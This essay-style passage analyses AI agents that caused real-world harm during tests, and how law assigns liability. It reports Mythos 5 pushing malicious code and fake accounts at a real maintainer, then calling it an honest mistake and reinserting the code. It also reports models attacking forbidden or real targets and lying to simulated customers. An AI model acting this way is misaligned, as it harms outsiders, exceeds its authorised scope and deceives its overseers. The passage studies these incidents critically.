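Some attacks are real but authorised. In September 2019 Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security company Coalfire entered the Dallas County courthouse in Iowa at night. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire to test security at several court buildings. When deputies responded to the alarm, the two men showed them a letter of authorisation, and the deputies phoned officials who confirmed it.

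The sheriff arrested them anyway. He said the building belonged to the county, so the state had no right to let anyone break into it. State officials also said they had not expected a break-in at night. DeMercurio and Wynn spent the night in jail on burglary charges, which prosecutors reduced to trespass and then dropped in January 2020. The two men sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

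They really did enter the building, so they were not pretending. Their defence was that they had permission, and a person can be wrong about that alone. An AI model made a mistake of this kind in one of four incidents that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, assessed in September 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 was taking part in a hacking exercise against a fictional company, and a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. It found a real company with a similar name, recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, and attacked it, assuming that the exercise covered it.

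Unlike the men from Coalfire, the model had no letter authorising its actions. But when researchers reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented most of the harm.

### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help criminals hack computers. To test hacking ability, it uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time, and that the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general release models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of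 OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet.

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

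In the worst run, after permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. It submitted a malicious change and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to fix it, and then tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never accepted the change. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

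In some of the exercises, the instructions also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of ten such runs. A mistake about what was real cannot explain this, because the instructions applied whether or not the network was real.

### What happened when researchers replayed it

AISI and Anthropic shared their findings with each other and published separate reports on 23 October 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run for AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, starting from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious change. A simulator replaced the internet, so the replays could not hurt anyone.

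An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. In the original run, the summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and things, so an early mistake could pass from one summary to the next. The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones, then added as many as 16 clarifications that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

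After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs. They counted a run as a continued attack even if the model only prepared its next harmful step, so it did not necessarily deliver malicious code every time.

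Six of the seven models in the main comparison often kept attacking in conditions where, if asked, they said a real person would be harmed. The result depended partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated, and listed 15 that were clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes argued that responsible testers would never let an exercise depend on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. That argument assumes the testers wanted the model to attack the maintainer. All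 the invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that let the model continue, which is why the researchers describe its reasoning as "motivated".

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic rated this run about as serious as another Mythos 5 incident it had described in September. Anthropic also reviewed eight other runs and found further unsanctioned actions, including Mythos 5 publishing a fake payment page to spread malware. Newer models behaved better in the two organisations' tests. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test.

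### What evidence of a model's "belief" can show

When AISI disclosed the incident in August, it said it did not yet know how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", as Axios quotes it. In July, Anthropic had been more confident about the incidents in its own exercises, saying that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs.

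Anthropic had by then studied another Mythos 5 run in detail. In this exercise, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted evidence as coming from real systems in about 1% of its actions.

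Researchers can look for a model's beliefs in its written reasoning, but that reasoning does not always include everything that affects what the model does. They can ask it questions, but the answers depend on how they ask. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when researchers told it that the operators would not read the reply. Researchers can also use software that translates a model's internal activity into words, though Anthropic warns that the output is sometimes made up. In this case, it gave weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

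A mistake is a good excuse largely because the person would have behaved differently if they had known the truth. Researchers can test this directly with a model by changing the facts and watching what it does, and this gives the best evidence. Courts cannot run the same test on people. They could not, for example, repeat the morning at Kuala Lumpur airport with a warning label on the liquid to see whether Aisyah would still have touched Kim's face.

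The results for Mythos 5 are mixed. In Anthropic's reruns, added signs that the internet was real made the model much more likely to write that it might be, but did not noticeably change its actions. In one rerun it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". A person who wrote that would have trouble denying recklessness. But when a message stated outright that the server was on the public internet and not a copy, the model never uploaded the software by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

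That seems to conflict with AISI's replays, in which 16 clarifications made no difference to how often the model attacked. Where the information was placed may explain part of the difference in results. Anthropic found that a reminder about the limits of the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the model's input, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. AISI had put its clarifications in a long summary of earlier work.

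This can show how a model's statements and actions change with the evidence, which is enough to judge whether the "belief" led to the attack, but it can't show that a model sincerely believes something in the way a person does. Another limit is that every replay is in fact a simulation, so a model that calls it one is right. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main results on the replays because it recognised this too often.

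### Lying to customers who do not exist

Many tests of AI agents use fully simulated businesses. In Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, a model runs an imaginary vending machine business for a simulated year. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, had promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. The model also lied to suppliers about the prices that others had offered, and in a version with several competing models it proposed that they fix prices together. Its reasoning contained signs that it recognised it was in a simulation.

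Other tests have produced similar behaviour. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business test, even though it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models from several companies that assisted fraud or sabotaged code while working as agents in experimental scenarios.

If a model treats the business as a game, its lies resemble a bluff in poker. No customer lost money, and the people running the test wanted to see what the model would do. Lying in a game doesn't show that the model would lie to real customers. The instruction to do whatever it takes weakens the evidence further, because the model could reasonably interpret it as permission to play ruthlessly. A test that told the model to obey the law and treat customers honestly would be more informative.

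The defence is weaker if the model took the customers to be real. Its lies then resemble Shivpuri's attempt, and it is just luck that nobody could lose money. A single record of a simulated year is often not enough to tell whether it did, since a model may mention a simulation in one step and write about real customers in the next.

### Whether pretence should excuse an agent

The strongest argument for excusing Mythos 5 is that AISI had put it in an exercise that was partly fictional. The network it had to attack was simulated, so it was natural to ask whether other things were simulated too. If a film company handed an actor nine fake guns and one real one, most people would blame the company before the actor.

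Aisyah and Huong said that other people had invented the prank and deceived them about it. But Mythos 5 chose the maintainer's project itself, though the exercise had not assigned it as a target, and came up with its own reasons for treating it as fictional. The reruns also suggest that this mistake was not the main reason it attacked, because it usually continued when the evidence indicated that the target was real. The excuse is more convincing for another model in Anthropic's assessment, which spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that they were not, and stopped as soon as it realised the error. Even that model went on attacking in most reruns.

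Others would say that pretence is irrelevant once the effects are real, since the maintainer had to deal with malicious code and fake accounts however the model described them in its reasoning. This view is right for stopping an attack and repairing the damage, and it matches the law on possessing firearms, under which a sincere belief that a pistol is a toy is no defence. But it does not help prevent the next attack, because it treats all mistakes alike. Clearer instructions about what was allowed made a large difference to Opus 4.7 but worked less reliably with Mythos 5, so a developer who ignored why each model attacked would choose the wrong remedy for one of them.

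A third position is that even pretend misconduct can show a disposition worth acting on. Police rely on this when an officer poses as a hired killer, since a person who pays for a murder is dangerous even if the officer was never going to commit it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even when its output states that it is in a simulation, partly because such statements sometimes appear during real work. OpenAI found them in 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined.

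An actor who plays murderers is no more likely than anyone else to commit murder, and he can be trusted because he reliably knows when he is on a stage. An agent that attacked only simulated people would be harmless if it could always identify them, but the July incident shows that at least one model cannot. The worrying disposition is therefore a readiness to decide on weak evidence that other people are not real. A company that finds evidence of this disposition can retrain the model or restrict its tools. Neither step is a punishment, so neither needs the degree of proof that a criminal court would require.

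Measuring the disposition is harder. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in at most 1%. But in 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were made up. Because of this, its attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person, though they still broke the rules of the exercise, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported in September.

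The low figures also need careful interpretation. Outputs from the newer Anthropic models often mentioned that the run might be a test of their conduct, while Mythos 5's did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-5.5 never delivered any malicious code, but its stated reasons for stopping were mainly practical obstacles rather than concern about harm. The Model Penal Code gives a defence to a person who voluntarily abandons an attempt, but not to one who gives up because the crime is too difficult, such as a burglar who can't break the lock.

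## Who answers for what a model writes or does

Retraining an AI agent after an attack may prevent another, but it does not compensate the victim. For that, a court needs a person or a company to hold responsible. Responsibility is usually easy to assign when someone deliberately uses a model to commit a crime. A man who asks a model for a forged passport intends the crime himself, and the model's role is much like that of an innocent agent. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody asked for a model's threat, lie or purchase, because the user did not intend it and the company's staff never saw it.

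In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that making the model a legal person would not solve this. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers can be legal persons, but they act through human officeholders whom courts can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder behind it. The main proposals therefore do not rely on legal personhood.

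### The user as the person who acts

Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site, but Perplexity got around Amazon's block by not identifying the assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and a district judge issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had applied the Act to an AI agent before.

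The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The judges held that "whoever" means a person and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user operates the tool, so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. One judge had asked at the June hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. The court did not need to answer that question, as the digital rights group EFF points out.

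The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an agent, but they also said Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. In a comment on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users instead of Perplexity. The court also did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for what its assistant does.

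Treating the user as the actor makes sense when the agent does what the user asked, but less sense when no human wanted the result. *Ninth Circuit* (Masnick, 2026) reports a general view that OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not break the hacking law when their models got into outside systems during tests, because nobody at either company decided to break in.

### An objective standard for providers

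Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would focus on the provider, the company that makes or runs the model. They note that courts already have two ways to handle intentions they cannot observe. A court can ascribe an intention, for example by presuming that someone intended an injury if they knew it was substantially certain. It can also ignore intention and ask what a reasonable person would have done.

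Under this proposal, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where an offence or civil wrong requires recklessness or worse from a human, courts would also ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. A company could not lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with an AI agent.

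Ayres and Balkin argue that the Supreme Court required recklessness in *Counterman* to keep people from censoring themselves, and that a program has no liberty to protect. The ordinary rules would still apply to a human user, who does have that liberty. By this reasoning, if a tenant sends his landlord a letter written by a chatbot without knowing that it threatens arson, his liability would depend on what he was aware of. The provider's would depend on whether it took reasonable steps to keep threats out of letters.

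Companies also respond to the risk of lawsuits, which is the weak point in this argument. A nervous provider may block thrillers along with threats, and readers would lose lawful stories. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts do not excuse a speaker who defames a public figure with "actual malice" just because listeners wanted to hear the statement. But actual malice means that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, so the reply does not show that carelessness should be enough for liability.

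Their two detailed examples, defamation and copyright, mostly concern damages, where an objective standard is easier to defend than for a prison sentence. Even in a civil case, a developer may say that nobody could have predicted the strange way an agent caused harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that accepting this excuse would put responsibility in the wrong place. A more sensible test would be whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Nobody could have guessed which programmer Mythos 5 would target in the AI Security Institute's test, but an attack on some outsider was a foreseeable risk of giving a hacking agent live internet access.

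### Agents built to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) would place legal duties on the agent itself and require developers to design it to refuse illegal acts, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The agent would be a "legal actor", with duties but not necessarily rights. They accept that we should blame the stabber and not the knife, but they think it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could detect that someone was about to use it for murder.

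They suggest that a court could decide what an agent "knew" or "intended" by looking at its instructions and the information it received, its written reasoning, or scientific evidence about its internal workings. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) likewise propose factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

O'Keefe and colleagues add that judging whether an agent complies with the law may often not require the mental element. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain property complies with the law of fraud, whatever it believes. This approach works well for fraud and hacking but less well for threats, because an agent that avoided all threatening words could not help a novelist write threatening dialogue.

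The proposal is most valuable where lawsuits are weak, for example because officials have immunity. It also depends on agents acting on what they can explain. Mythos 5 showed that a model can recognise that an act is harmful and do it anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that agents will not obey the law by default, and they do not want duties on the agent to excuse its developer. If they did, a company could blame a machine that has no money to pay damages.

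### Makers of deepfake tools

A victim of a sexual deepfake often cannot find out who made it, and if she can, he may have no money to pay her. Section 230 protects the platform where he posted it. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) therefore proposes that she sue the company that made the AI tool, under the ordinary American law on defective products. The paper argues that section 230 does not protect these companies.

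The defect would be a design that lacks adequate safeguards and lets users make sexual deepfakes of identifiable people easily, anonymously and untraceably. A court could order the company to compensate the victim or give up its profits. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues doubt that the same claim would work for political deepfakes, partly because of free speech, but they expect the safeguards to reduce those too.

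Their argument against relying on users' liability is stronger for compensation than for criminal law, since police did identify James Strahler and the employees in Elyria. Their proposal suits an app built to undress people, because a safeguard there seems unlikely to block any legitimate use. For a general image editor, a court would have to decide how many harmless pictures the company must block to stop the harmful ones. Making users traceable would not be enough, since many people in the Grok episode made their requests in public anyway.

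### Whether a model's output is protected speech

A provider in the United States may defend against any of these claims by arguing that its model's output is protected speech. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, made this argument after Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which courts treat as speech.

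In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. According to Courthouse News, she objected that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that they were "at this stage", a limit that an article on the Free Speech Center site emphasises. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' words. The case settled before she had to decide whether those words were speech.

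In the same month, a Georgia court decided a defamation case without ruling on whether a model's output is speech. The radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown actual malice. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that by applying the actual malice test, the court treated the output as capable of defaming someone.

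Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) found that courts had still given no definitive guidance on the matter by July. A widow suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect the company. Courts applied ordinary free speech law to AI-generated material in *Kohls* and *Anderegg*, but those cases concerned people who had chosen to make a video or a picture, and how the law treats words that no person chose remains an open question.

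Opponents of First Amendment protection for a language model's output say that the model strings words together without meaning to communicate anything. Supporters can answer that readers benefit from protection whatever the model means. This argument is stronger, because a court can accept it without finding that the model has a mind. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a warning that, without protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, concludes that the First Amendment covers many outputs.

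AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* points out that even if a model's output is protected speech, the usual exceptions, such as defamation, true threats and obscenity, would still apply. But a true threat requires a speaker who was at least reckless, so a court would have to decide whose state of mind counts. Garcia's case suggests one way around this. Judge Conway allowed product claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. A missing age check is clearly such a defect, but a missing filter is harder to classify because a filter works by blocking content.

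### Printing plates, fraud kits and AI models

A legislature can also punish people who make or supply a harmful tool, before anyone uses it. English law has several offences of this kind.

| Offence | The tool | The design or intention it requires | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, section 17 | Anything for making counterfeit notes, such as a printing plate | The defendant intends someone to use it to make notes that will pass as genuine | 10 years |
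| The same section, lesser offence | The same | The defendant knows that it was specially designed or adapted for making counterfeit notes, and has no lawful authority or excuse | 2 years |
| Fraud Act 2006, section 7 | Any article, including software and data | The maker or supplier knows it was designed or adapted for fraud, or intends someone to use it for fraud | 10 years |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A | Any article for hacking, including software | The maker or supplier intends someone to use it for hacking, or the supplier believes that someone is likely to | 2 years |
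| Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced | An AI tool for making CSAM | Someone made or adapted the tool for that purpose | 5 years |

The British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025, and the House of Lords was still considering it at the start of 2026. Its AI offence covers making, supplying or possessing such a tool, but it can apply only to what people do after it takes effect.

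These offences are hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have many uses, unlike a plate engraved with a £20 note. Stable Diffusion can produce abuse images, but nobody specially designed it to do so. The Fraud Act would apply much more easily to a single-purpose website like OnlyFake, and the AI offence to an image model that someone had adapted with photographs of abuse.

Intention is no easier to prove. A large provider knows that some of its customers will commit fraud, but it does not want them to. The hacking offence comes closest to covering a provider, because a supplier need only believe that criminal use is likely. But its wording suits someone who sells a program to one suspicious buyer. A company with a hundred million customers can be almost certain that at least one will misuse its model and still think it very unlikely that any particular customer will. If the first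 belief were enough, the offence could cover supplying most capable coding models.

### One image on three systems in Germany

German law deals with general-purpose tools through its rules on helping someone else's crime. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues asked two public prosecutors and two legal scholars to analyse the same scenarios separately and then resolve their differences. A person in Germany who uses AI to make a realistic sexual image of a child who does not exist is the main offender, whichever system they use.

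The provider may be guilty of aiding and abetting, but German criminal law applies only to individuals, so a prosecutor would charge the company's legal representative. A conviction requires at least "conditional intent", which roughly means that the person foresaw the crime as a possibility and accepted it, rather than merely being careless.

If the man downloads a model and runs it on his own computer, the provider's guilt depends on how good the model's safeguards were when he downloaded it. If they were state of the art at that time and kept the risk tolerably low, the provider is probably not guilty, even if they are out of date by the time he makes the image. Because the standard is the one that applies when the model is downloaded rather than when it was published, a researcher who leaves an old model in a public archive runs a growing legal risk.

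If he uses a hosted service instead, the provider's safeguards have to be up to date each time he makes a request. The provider may also learn what he is doing. A provider that unknowingly stores the image commits no crime, but once it learns of the image, it must promptly remove or block it. A provider that knowingly lets users share such images may be guilty of helping to distribute them, and one that knowingly sells them may be a main offender.

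If a user commits a crime with a model that a third party has fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose), responsibility shifts mainly to that third party. The original developer is further from the crime but could still be liable. Fine-tuning a model to produce abuse images makes the third party's intent clear, and fine-tuning it to produce nudity may help prove intent.

Terms of use that forbid abuse images do not protect the provider and may even count against it by suggesting that it foresaw the crime. The risk is greater for a provider that did nothing to enforce its ban. A provider with good safeguards has little to fear from its own terms, and so has little reason to leave the ban out.

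All this is a prediction, because Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no criminal case against a provider of generative AI. They do mention a warning from the early internet, when a Munich court in 1998 gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had used its service to reach abuse images. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year.

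### A watch bought during a role-play

Suppose a woman in the United States uses a companion chatbot that can also shop with her saved bank card. In a story they are writing together, she plays a queen and tells her minister to send the ambassador a gold watch. The chatbot, playing the minister, orders a real one for $600. Nobody has committed fraud, since she did not mean to buy anything and the shop was paid. If the shop refuses a refund, who should bear the cost?

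If the user is the one who acts, she has to pay for the purchase. The Ninth Circuit applied that idea only to the hacking law, but extending it to purchases would treat the agent's order as if she had placed it herself. The shop had no way of knowing about the story.

Ayres and Balkin would also hold her to the contract, because they think a person cannot get out of a deal by saying she did not know what her AI agent was doing. But they would let her bring a claim against the provider if it had been careless. A human assistant who bought the watch during a game would have been careless, and the provider should not be held to a lower standard because it used a chatbot. A company that combines role-play with shopping can easily foresee the risk.

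An agent designed as *Law-Following AI* proposes should have checked before spending her money. Criminal law alone might not require this, because a human who honestly misunderstood her would lack the dishonesty needed for theft. But the agent would have to avoid taking someone's money without consent, even without dishonesty. If it failed, she would still need someone else to repay her.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues wrote about deepfakes, but their reasoning could extend to a chatbot that spends money without asking for confirmation. However, American courts generally do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. The same limit might defeat a negligence claim of the kind Ayres and Balkin have in mind, which would leave the user to sue under contract or consumer protection law.

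| Proposal | Who bears the $600 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The user acts | The woman | She was using the tool |
| Objective standard | The woman at first, then the provider if it was careless | Whether a reasonable provider would have asked her to confirm |
| Law-following agent | Nobody, if the agent asks first; otherwise the proposal needs another rule | Whether the agent had her consent to spend |
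| Defective design | The provider, if courts extend the proposal and allow the claim | Whether the missing confirmation was a defect |

The objective standard gives the fairest result here. It protects the shop, which did nothing wrong, and puts the cost on the company, which could have prevented the mistake. A single message outside the story, showing the price and asking whether she wanted to pay, would have been enough. If she had pressed "confirm" on that message, she would have to pay for the watch, even if she was still thinking of herself as a queen.
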